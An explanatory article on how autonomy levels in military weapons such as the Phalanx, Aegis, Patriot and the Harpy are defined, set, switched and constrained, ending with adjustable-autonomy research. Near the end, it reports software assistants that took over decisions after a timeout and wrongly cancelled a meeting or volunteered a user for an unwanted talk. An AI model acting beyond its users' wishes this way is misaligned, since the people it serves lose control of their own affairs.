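# Degree of autonomy as a design variable in military systems: how it is set, changed, limited by conditions and made known to others

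## What is a weapon's degree of autonomy?

A weapon's degree of autonomy is how much of its work it does without a human decision at that moment. The work includes moving, searching, picking out a target and firing. Machines have done parts of it for decades. In the Vietnam War, bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen, and air-defence systems of the 1980s could detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Many modern weapons can run at more than one degree of autonomy, so a designer has to decide which settings to build in and a commander has to choose among them. People nearby, friendly or not, have an interest in knowing which setting is chosen.

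The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships to shoot down missiles and aircraft in the last seconds of their approach. In manual operation, it finds and tracks an incoming object, recommends firing, and waits for a sailor to press the button. In automatic operation, it fires on its own, and the sailor's job is to stop it if something looks wrong. In both modes, a person has to switch it on, and operators set the limits of speed and approach angle that define a threat. The human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that the gun then engages anything that fits those limits, including friendly aircraft.

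Each of these is a mode, a named setting that fixes how much the machine does by itself in one or more of its functions. Its autonomy level is how much of a given task it performs in that mode without a human decision. The Phalanx uses the same radar, computer and ammunition in both modes. The only difference is whether a sailor or the machine releases fire, so the autonomy level describes that function rather than the whole gun.

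The functions that matter for most weapons are navigating, detecting objects, selecting one of them as a target and engaging it. Lawyers and diplomats argue about the critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A weapon can be highly autonomous in one function and not at all in another. On an ordinary drone flight, the operator steers the camera by hand while the autopilot flies the aircraft. Jeffrey Caton's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a survey for the U.S. Army War College, uses this example to answer a Pentagon rule of thumb that an aircraft cannot be both autonomous and under remote control. A naval mine, by contrast, does not navigate, but it explodes under whatever ship sets it off, with no human decision.

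### The scales and what they measure

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form that engineers usually cite, it has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
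6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

The Phalanx is at level 5 in manual mode. In automatic mode it is near level 6, but leans toward level 7 because the sailor is not guaranteed a fixed time to veto.

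These numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what happens if the operator does nothing. The weapon holds fire at level 5 but shoots at level 6. The step from 8 to 9 only affects who hears about the shot afterwards. As the levels rise, the scale also shifts from describing who thinks of the options to who authorises the act, and then to who gets a report.

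In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly solved this problem by dividing a task into four stages (taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and giving each its own level, which produces a profile instead of a single number. The Phalanx has a high level at three stages in both modes, and only its level for choosing an action changes. The model was intended to help designers, who propose a profile and check it first for its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill, then against the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Where those consequences would be very serious, the three researchers favoured more automation in gathering and analysing information than in choosing what to do.

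That advice is harder to follow for weapons than it looks. Once the computer has analysed a radar track and labelled it a missile, an operator with four seconds left has very little to decide. The decision stage may nominally be at level 5, but the analysis stage has in effect already determined the decision.

Military writing mostly uses a coarser division. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Caton places the three on one spectrum, from controlled to supervised to fully autonomous operation, and treats autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator. The categories depend only on where a person can intervene in a single engagement, so a weapon counts as "on the loop" whether its supervisor has ten seconds or ten minutes,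 and regardless of what the supervisor can see.

### The definitions of the United States

Much of the international debate uses terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023, and its definitions depend on who selects the target.

An autonomous weapon system is any weapon which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one type of autonomous weapon system, designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement, even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still, by itself, find, track and rank possible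 targets, time the shot and home in on the target.

So the power to override does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. A Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon system under this definition, even when a sailor is ready to override it. The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is nearly unchanged.

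Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group." The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile that an operator fires at the formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that the operator sends out to look for tanks of that model is autonomous. The distinction is even finer for homing missiles that lock on after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, the missile would select a target from among the ships there. Its category therefore depends on how people use it, and an engineer could not determine it by examining the hardware.

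The label "autonomous" also covers weapons as different as the Phalanx and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, so the label alone does not show how much a weapon's crew knows or controls. A crew launches the Harpy into a general area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into the radar and destroys both. At launch, the crew does not know which radar it will hit, when it will hit, or who will be nearby, and they cannot control it afterward. The Phalanx stays on a crewed ship and fires at objects closing on that ship, while people watch it and can physically disable it.

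People use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that chooses whom to kill and when. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on this policy area at the Pentagon, describe this confusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). They write that the public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly over the difference between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". After a decade of talks, negotiators in Geneva have only recently agreed how to characterise such weapons and have not yet defined them.

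The American wording may change soon, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that people routinely confuse the existing categories and that an update could tighten them. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further. It argues that the weapon is no longer just the drone or the munition, and that the definition should include the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. Horowitz and Kahn instead classify software that recommends targets to a commander as a decision aid, because people decide whether to proceed and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. The two positions are closer than they sound when people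 examine each recommendation. But if people approve a long list in a hurry, the software is in practice selecting the targets, and a definition limited to the munition would not cover that.

### Do levels mislead?

Several writers think it is a mistake to describe autonomy in levels at all. Caton makes a mild version of this objection. He argues that autonomy is a function that varies with the context and the mission rather than a fixed property of a system, and that one system may have subsystems in different modes at different points of the same mission. This rules out a single level for a whole weapon, but not a level for one function at one time.

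David Kaber, an engineer whose 2018 framework Schraagen discusses at length, uses a much stricter definition. An autonomous agent must be viable in its environment, independent of help from others, and self-governing, meaning free to set its own goals. An agent that lacks self-governance is merely automated, with no degrees in between, so "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer. Under this definition, neither the Phalanx nor any other weapon now in service is autonomous. The Phalanx copes with conditions at sea and needs no help within its defined task, but it does not set its own goals.

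Schraagen concedes that such a strict definition may be tidier for scholars but rejects it for practical reasons. It would reclassify today's weapons as "highly automated" without changing how lethal they are. Kaber's argument also weakens the case for levels less than it seems to, because he objects to grading autonomy but not to grading automation. An officer who asks how much of the firing sequence runs without a sailor would get the same answer in Kaber's terms, except that it would be called a level of automation.

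Schraagen proposes "bounded autonomy", modelled on the economist Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people reason sensibly, but only within a simplified picture of a world too complex for them. A weapon likewise acts by itself only within a simplified model that people have given it. Schraagen separates platform autonomy, the machine's capacity to select and engage targets after activation, from mission autonomy, the tasks, conditions and constraints that people set beforehand. The second term is misleading because it refers to the human share. Hundreds of people may work on those constraints before launch, sometimes for months. Schraagen compares looking only at the seconds after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the whole hospital produced.

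Schraagen concludes that guided missiles and loitering munitions differ only in degree, because people programmed the target parameters of both. This goes too far, since the same reasoning would cover mines, whose triggers people also choose. The crew that fires a guided missile knows what it is aimed at, whereas the crew that launches a Harpy knows only a description, and anything in the area that matches it is at risk. The philosopher Linda Eggert makes the related objection that control before activation does not show that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen quotes this and accepts it as true, but replies that proper testing should expose any gap between what people intended and what the weapon does. Testing can do that for conditions the testers thought of, but Schraagen himself warns that other conditions arise in war.

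A level of autonomy can still describe one function, in one mode, on a stated task. It indicates whether a human must act before the weapon uses force, or whether the weapon will use force unless a human intervenes. To be useful, the level must be reported with the time available to the operator, the information on the operator's screen, and the limits people set in advance.

A weapon's autonomy level also doesn't measure meaningful human control, the phrase that many governments and campaigners use for their goal. Roughly, it means that people understand and influence a use of force enough for the decision to be theirs and for them to answer for it. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each shot has a low autonomy level, but an operator who approves each one in two seconds, based on one word on a screen, has very little control. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education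 site, 42 states, not including Australia, backed the term "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Britain speaks of achieving it through "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive asks instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". None of these phrases contains a threshold. Schraagen breaks the idea into three questions: control over what, by whom, and to what end? Requiring full knowledge of the target area and the means to abort every attack would rule out whole classes of precision-guided munitions, as well as guns like the Phalanx, and could lead to more civilian deaths.

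### Capability, setting, permission and expectation

Much of the confusion about a weapon's degree of autonomy comes from failing to distinguish four things: what the weapon can do, which mode its operators have chosen, what current orders allow, and what outsiders believe the weapon will do. Orders may allow less than the chosen mode makes possible, and outsiders' beliefs may match none of the other three.

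Suppose a warship with a Phalanx gun is entering a busy harbour. The gun can fire automatically, but the crew has set it to manual. The captain's orders permit automatic fire only under missile attack, though the gun may have no mechanism to enforce them. The pilot of a small plane overhead knows that such guns can fire automatically but doesn't know the mode or the orders, and so turns away. If a sailor then switches the gun to automatic by mistake, the setting changes, but the gun's capability, the captain's orders and the pilot's belief do not.

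The American definitions fall on both sides of this distinction, defining "autonomous" by what a weapon *can* do and "semi-autonomous" by what it *is intended* to do. Read literally, a weapon with an automatic mode that its owners never mean to use fits both definitions. The directive addresses the most obvious case, a weapon with both kinds of mode, by treating it as autonomous for approval, but the two definitions still use different criteria.

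Battlefield reports usually describe what a weapon can do, but readers take them as accounts of how it was used. In 2021 a UN panel described Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya as able to attack without a data link to their operators, and people still dispute whether this was the first use of a "killer robot". The lack of a data link is equally consistent with a munition that searched for its own target and one that flew to a target its operator had already picked.

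## Why do weapons have several levels, and how are they set?

Designers build several autonomy levels into a weapon because no single level suits every situation it may face. A warship may spend months among fishing boats and airliners, where the worst mistake would be to fire, and then come under a missile attack that it must counter without delay. The best setting depends on how much time there is to react, how many targets arrive at once, how busy the operators are, whether they can still reach the weapon by radio, and how much harm hitting the wrong target would do.

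### A time budget

In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds (25,000 ÷ 300). The radar could not detect it much earlier, because the curve of the earth hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is roughly this close.

Suppose a sailor needs 12 seconds to look at a radar track, judge it hostile and approve a shot. That is fast enough for one missile, but eight missiles arriving together need 8 × 12 = 96 seconds, and the ship has only 83. The sailor finishes six approvals and is still working on the seventh when the missiles hit.

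The real margin is smaller, because the ship's own missiles need time to reach the attackers. Suppose they travel at 900 metres per second and must meet the attackers at least 3 km from the ship. The attackers reach that distance after 73 seconds, so the last useful launch is at about 70 seconds. By then the sailor has approved only five shots. A second sailor would solve the problem, since each would then handle four missiles, which would take 48 seconds.

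Adding people doesn't help much against a faster missile. At 900 metres per second, the attackers arrive in 28 seconds, and the last useful launch comes at about 21 seconds. Each sailor can approve one shot in that time, so stopping all eight missiles would take eight sailors with no other duties.

If the computer instead fires unless a sailor stops it, and needs two seconds per missile, it launches against all eight within 16 seconds, which is early enough at either speed. But in that time the sailor can properly examine only one track. The other seven shots rely on the computer's classification alone, unless the sailor notices something odd or the crew can still destroy one of the ship's own missiles in flight. Supervision with a veto doesn't give the sailor more time to check, but the ship now fires at unchecked tracks instead of letting them through. Which is worse depends on how likely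 one of those tracks is to be an airliner.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that can't respond to a missile attack in time. Its crew has set the air-defence system to wait for permission, and the missiles, flying at three times the speed of sound, hit less than five seconds after the alarm. The story isn't evidence of how likely this is, but its arithmetic is right, since a missile at that speed covers 5 km in five seconds.

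Some threats leave no time for approval or a veto. Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit an armoured vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, 10 metres is enough. All 17 models in the survey run the whole sequence from detection to firing by themselves. A crew can switch the system off or override it, but has no time to approve or veto each shot. Many models use explosive rounds, so the decision to switch one on can also endanger soldiers and civilians near the vehicle.

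### Workload, lost contact and mistakes

People also have limited attention. In Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), US Navy captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, explains why he would not do everything by hand. He says manual control "works well if it's one or two missiles or threats", but the ten or twelve people on watch can miss a cruise missile when several come in from different directions, because they may also be directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter.

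Too little work also causes problems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes highly trained drone crews who watch a house for hours to see whether someone comes out. The tedium can make them complacent, so that they miss opportunities or kill civilians by mistake. A machine could do the watching and leave the judging to the crew. In a missile raid, by contrast, people take too long to do the judging. More autonomy does not always reduce the workload, because one person supervising several machines may have too much to follow, even if each machine does most of its own work.

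A remotely piloted weapon depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. In Ukraine, Russian jamming constantly cut pilots off from their small attack drones, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Some Ukrainian units turned to fibre-optic cables several kilometres long, which jammers can't affect but which can break. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks also cites the disruption of remotely piloted systems as a reason weapons with AI became necessary in that war. Some Ukrainian weapons can now fly the last stretch on their own. If the pilot picks the target before the link fails, the drone needs autonomy only in steering.

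The harm a mistake could do is usually a reason to choose a lower level of autonomy. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. This harm grows with the danger of the task and the delay before correction. If a weapon needs approval for each shot, its operator can stop after the first bad one. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might fail in the same way at the same time.

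Correction can be slow even on a crewed ship. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighters in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target after the crew ejected, and the other passed within a plane's length or two of the second jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed and the equipment for recognising them was working. After the first report of the shooting, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A launcher that wrongly fired every ten seconds would fire about 30 times in that period. In the Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", among other things. Neither account gives the setting of the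 ship's air-defence system, so the case doesn't show whether more automation would have helped or hurt.

A lower level of autonomy isn't always safer, though. In 1988 the crew of another American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and sending civilian signals. *Army of None* argues that well-written automatic rules would have kept the ship from firing. That is plausible, since the airliner was on a normal commercial route, but it assumes that the crew had written the rules well and would have left the decision to the automatic system.

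Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez conclude in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, that high autonomy is often undesirable and that, for many tasks, a mix of human and machine control works better than either extreme because it gets the benefits of both. The right mix depends on the situation, so somebody has to be able to set it. People do this in three ways: they switch between modes the designer has built in, write rules in advance for the machine to apply, or choose which weapon to send.

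### Switching modes

The Phalanx has the simplest arrangement, a switch between manual and automatic modes. Its computer compares an object's speed with limits that operators set, and checks whether the object is getting closer and whether it will hit the ship if it keeps its course. If operators widened the speed limits in automatic mode, the gun could fire at more kinds of aircraft without a change of mode. Crews of air-defence weapons generally also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, but few guns of this type carry equipment for requesting an aircraft's identity.

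Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that public information is scarce, but they assume such guns normally run in automatic mode under supervision because the guns are a ship's last defence. Nobody can call back the rounds once the gun has fired. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a similar switch for the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines data from a ship's sensors and assigns its weapons. The system either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker or launches decoys.

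In 2003, crews of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system against aircraft and ballistic missiles, could choose among a few modes but could not change the logic inside them, which the designers had set years earlier. The computer classified an object by features such as its speed, altitude and transponder signal, and displayed it as hostile if it matched the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile. In automatic mode, the computer could then engage the object while the crew watched.

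That mode suited heavy missile attacks, which the crews in Iraq did not face. Montgomery cites a Pentagon review of the war's first 30 days, when Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. For every enemy missile there were more than 4,000 friendly flights that a crew could mistake for one, and Patriot batteries did shoot down allied aircraft. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a crew can quickly return to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. But the crew first has to notice that the mode no longer fits.

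Sentry guns are fixed or vehicle-mounted turrets that watch a border or a base. The SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung completed in 2006, reportedly had no autonomous firing mode. It detected a person by heat and movement and alerted an operator, who took over the gun, spoke to the person through its loudspeaker, and decided whether to shoot. Each gun needed at least an operator and a commander. The gun had high autonomy in watching and low autonomy in firing, and this division stayed the same throughout an engagement.

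Published accounts of these guns conflict. Saxon lists weapons on the South Korean and Israeli borders as autonomous, able to detect approaching soldiers and respond with lethal force. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who looked at each model separately a year later, found that both the SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech hand control to a person. They also found that South Korea never placed the SGR-A1 in the demilitarised zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. By 2017 the gun was out of service. Their account is more specific and probably the better guide, although it also depends on what companies and journalists have disclosed.

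Buyers of a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, asked for a lower level of autonomy. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to detect, warn and shoot by itself, but prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes. The company added safeguards and now offers three modes. In the most restrictive mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. In the middle one, an operator supervises and can intervene, and in the least restrictive one, nobody supervises in real time. DODAAM said that all its users had chosen the most restrictive mode. This is the seller's own account, but the choice would make sense for a gun that can't tell a soldier from a civilian. A customer could change the configuration later without buying a new gun.

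### Writing rules in advance

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. It has four settings for firing:

- In Manual, the crew carries out each engagement directly.
- In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the computer does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
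- In Auto-Special, the computer fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

The first three differ in how much preparation the computer does. Only Auto-Special changes what happens when nobody acts.

Aegis lets its crew apply different settings to different kinds of target at the same time. The crew does this with doctrine statements, if-then rules that the ship's central computer applies to radar tracks. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, these statements "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". The conditions can include a track's position, altitude, course and speed, its response to an electronic request for identification, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

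In a hypothetical example, one statement might assign a track to Auto-Special if it is in the air, approaching the ship, faster than 250 metres per second, lower than 100 metres and not identifying itself as friendly. Another might assign all other unidentified aircraft to Auto SM. With both active, the ship would fire on a track that met the first set of conditions unless someone intervened, but would fire on a slower, unidentified aircraft at 9,000 metres only if someone acted.

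A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the weapons the ship may meet. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf needs different rules from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently. The captain approves the statements and decides when to activate them. Galluch divided his into rules for normal conditions, when the crew has time to evaluate each threat, and rules for saturation, when it does not. He could activate all the saturation rules with one button.

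Such flexibility makes the rules harder to check. Ten statements that the crew can switch on or off separately produce 1,024 possible combinations, and two rules that are sensible alone may cause problems where they overlap. Grouping the statements cuts the number of combinations a captain is likely to use, and Galluch's crew tested how the rules in a group overlapped. When a ship arrives in a new area, its crew also runs the rules with the weapons locked to check whether anything nearby would trigger a shot in peacetime. The lock is a physical key called the fire inhibit switch. Until someone turns it, no voltage reaches the launchers, whatever the software commands. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires them to describe what a ship can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, to help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine.

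*Army of None* describes a simulator demonstration in which Galluch's team showed all four settings. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special the missile left within "a handful of heartbeats", but an officer still turned the key just before the shot and turned it back straight afterwards. The team also destroyed a simulated missile in flight by pressing a button, so a launch on Aegis isn't necessarily final. These times suggest that 12 seconds per approval is optimistic for a fully manual shot. However, the demonstration used one target at a time, and an officer busy with eight incoming missiles might leave the key on.

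It is less clear how often the Navy uses Auto-Special. Montgomery writes that the Navy always keeps a deliberate human step before firing, which in practice makes Aegis semi-autonomous. She found two reasons in her interviews with operators. Officers believe that a decision to kill belongs to the captain, and they don't fully trust the system. They find it hard to follow how the doctrine statements interact, and they know that weather and coastlines can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones. Galluch described Auto-Special as a setting for a "kill or be killed" situation and was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active. The two accounts agree if crews prepare and test Auto-Special but almost never use it. Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous as missiles get faster. Her argument is stronger for ships that expect an attack than for ships in crowded peacetime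 waters, where a single mistaken launch could start a conflict.

Patriot and Aegis differ mainly in who writes the rules. The automation on a Patriot battery in 2003 carried out the intentions of designers and testers, which the operators might not fully understand, while the automation on an Aegis ship carries out the captain's. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so the government should review them before it awards a contract. That fits the Patriot of 2003 well but Aegis less well, because Aegis crews keep rewriting the rules, though they can only use conditions that the designers programmed the computer to measure.

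### Choosing the weapon

A commander can also set the level by choosing which weapon to launch. Against a radar station, for example, the commander might choose between a missile aimed at that station and a Harpy. The two weapons have different levels of autonomy, so this choice sets the level without changing a mode on either one.

People set the Harpy's search area, search time and target type before launch, and these then stay fixed. The Harpy NG, a newer version, can search for nine hours, long enough for a mobile radar to drive from an empty field to the edge of a town. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the large majority of loitering munitions instead operated under remote control in 2017, and that only four in service, all Israeli, could find and attack targets entirely by themselves after launch.

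The same autonomy level can be acceptable in one weapon and not in another. Work describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones without human approval. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small American munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, also chose its own targets. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that it would hit the wrong things as the search grew longer or wider. A data link to an operator would have reduced this danger, but it would have raised the price and given an enemy something to attack.

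Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile gives its crew a choice of two modes. In one, the missile looks for armoured vehicles by itself in an area the crew has chosen after judging whether friendly troops or civilians might be there. In the other, the crew guides the missile onto a vehicle with a laser. The missile has no mode in which it finds a target and then waits for approval, so a crew that wants a person to pick the vehicle has to use the laser.

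Setting the level of autonomy by choosing the weapon is cruder than using Aegis's rules. It works only if the unit has more than one suitable weapon to hand, and with a weapon like the Harpy nobody can reverse the choice after launch. One advantage is that an operator can't accidentally put a weapon into an autonomous mode it doesn't have.

### Selectable autonomy on the market

Some manufacturers now sell small aircraft with several levels of autonomy. In 2019, Israel Aerospace Industries introduced the Mini Harpy, a loitering munition that can fly for two hours and has a range of 100 km. According to the company, an operator watches its video, approves the strike and can stop it up to the last moment. The company also offers "fully autonomous" operation. In *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a paper for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Kayser (2021) says this most likely means an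 attack without human approval, but that the company's material leaves it unclear.

Kayser warns that sales material is a poor guide to how weapons work. Some companies advertise autonomy because it sounds innovative, while others stress human control because they know the subject is controversial. Israel Aerospace Industries has done both. In 2015 it told Saxon that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes", yet it promoted the Harpy as a weapon that detects, engages and destroys radars autonomously. The company also said that the Harpy's loitering mode did not exist in its current systems, so the two statements may partly concern different versions.

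The Blowfish, a small armed helicopter from the Chinese company Ziyan, raises a similar problem. Kayser lists it as attacking automatically after an operator approves. Another description says that once a group of them receives an order to attack, they "will engage the target autonomously in a coordinated manner". Both could be true of one machine, depending on whether the operator approves a particular target or only the start of an attack. The Australian Drone 40 is a munition that soldiers fire from a grenade launcher. The chief executive of the company behind it reportedly promised that it would never attack without human confirmation, but it can already distinguish the radar profiles of certain targets, such as a T-72 tank. His promise therefore concerns how the company will let people use the weapon, which a later software update could change.

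Use in war is better evidence than a brochure, but it tends to concern narrower functions. ChinaTalk describes drones in Ukraine that steer themselves during the last part of the flight, in response to jamming. A Ukrainian unit that expects jamming can send a drone on a cable, which keeps a pilot in control for as long as the cable holds, or one that can finish the attack alone. The unit sets the level of autonomy by choosing which drone to launch, much as a commander does when choosing between a guided missile and a Harpy.

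## Who may change the level during an operation?

A crew that has prepared both a cautious and a permissive setting must also know who may switch between them during an operation. That authority could belong to people alone, to the machine, or to both.

Adjustable autonomy means that a system's autonomy level can change while it is in use. It is called adaptive autonomy when the machine itself starts the change, but engineers use these terms inconsistently. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ground robots with arms, reserves "adjustable" for systems whose level only humans can change and uses "sliding" for those in which the machine makes the changes. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) uses "adjustable" for software that varies its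 own autonomy. A buyer who reads "adjustable autonomy" in a brochure therefore can't tell whether a human or the machine changes the level.

Only a sailor can move the switch that sets the Phalanx's mode, so the system is adjustable but not adaptive. This makes it clear who is responsible for the mode, but a crew under attack may not have time to change it.

If the machine may change the level, the direction of the change matters. Contreras and colleagues describe a giant excavator that can lower its own autonomy by calling for an operator when its chance of success falls. They also suggest that a remotely controlled robot could raise its autonomy by switching to its own software when the radio link becomes slow. A weapon that lowers its autonomy by referring a doubtful target to a person at worst wastes time, whereas one that starts firing unaided because its operators are busy could kill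 someone by mistake.

If both the crew and the computer may change the level, their choices can conflict. Suppose a sailor selects manual and the computer switches back to automatic a second later. A rule that a human choice stands until a human changes it would prevent this, but it would also prevent the computer from taking over from a crew that chose manual and was later overwhelmed, which was the main reason for letting it change the level.

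Aegis is a mixed case. When a track meets the captain's conditions for Auto-Special, the machine starts a change that a person authorised hours or weeks earlier.

### Asking, waiting and taking over

Scerri and colleagues studied machine-initiated changes of level in an office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings.

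In early tests, a software assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third, following a rule it had learned, delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

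The researchers' figures help explain why a single time limit worked badly. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on their workstation, but an hour on a handheld device. If replies arrive at random with those average delays, about 63% of workstation replies arrive within a five-minute limit, compared with only about 8% of handheld replies.

Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers with a time limit for each. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent (the software) decides. A strategy can also include a step that buys time, such as delaying the meeting. With a weapon, this might mean turning the ship away or keeping a drone circling. To compare strategies, the researchers combined the quality of each party's decisions, the probability of a reply by a given time, the harm caused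 by waiting, and the advantages and disadvantages of buying time.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose an operator's decisions have a quality score of 0.95 and the machine's have a score of 0.70. The operator replies after a random delay that averages 10 seconds, and each second of waiting subtracts c from the quality score. If the operator has not replied after T seconds, the machine decides.

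The chance of a reply before the deadline is 1 − e^(−T/10). The average wait, including the cases that run to the deadline, is 10 times that chance. The expected value of the strategy is therefore:

Expected value = 0.70 + (0.25 − 10c)(1 − e^(−T/10))

Here 0.70 is the value of letting the machine decide at once, 0.25 is the operator's advantage over the machine, and 10c is the value lost by waiting 10 seconds for the operator. Waiting raises the expected value only if c is below 0.025 per second. If c is 0.01, a 10-second deadline raises the expected value to 0.79 and a 30-second deadline raises it to 0.84. If c is 0.04, the same deadlines lower it to 0.61 and 0.56.

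In this example, a deadline never helps. If waiting is worthwhile at all, the machine should wait indefinitely; otherwise it should decide immediately. Scerri and colleagues derive the general result that if the harm from delay grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply never changes, a system that has given control to a person should not take it back.

A deadline makes sense when delay suddenly does much more harm or when replies become less likely. In the earlier example of the faster missiles, an approval was useless after about 21 seconds. If replies take 10 seconds on average, about 12% of requests would still be unanswered by then, even with only one missile to consider.

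### If nobody answers

For meetings, Scerri and colleagues concluded that most strategies should end with the software deciding, because the harm from keeping coworkers waiting grew quickly. People dispute this last step when the decision is whether to kill. A weapon could instead hold fire if nobody answers. It already holds fire while it waits, so this rule needs no deadline, and the weapon can still act on a late reply if the target is still there.

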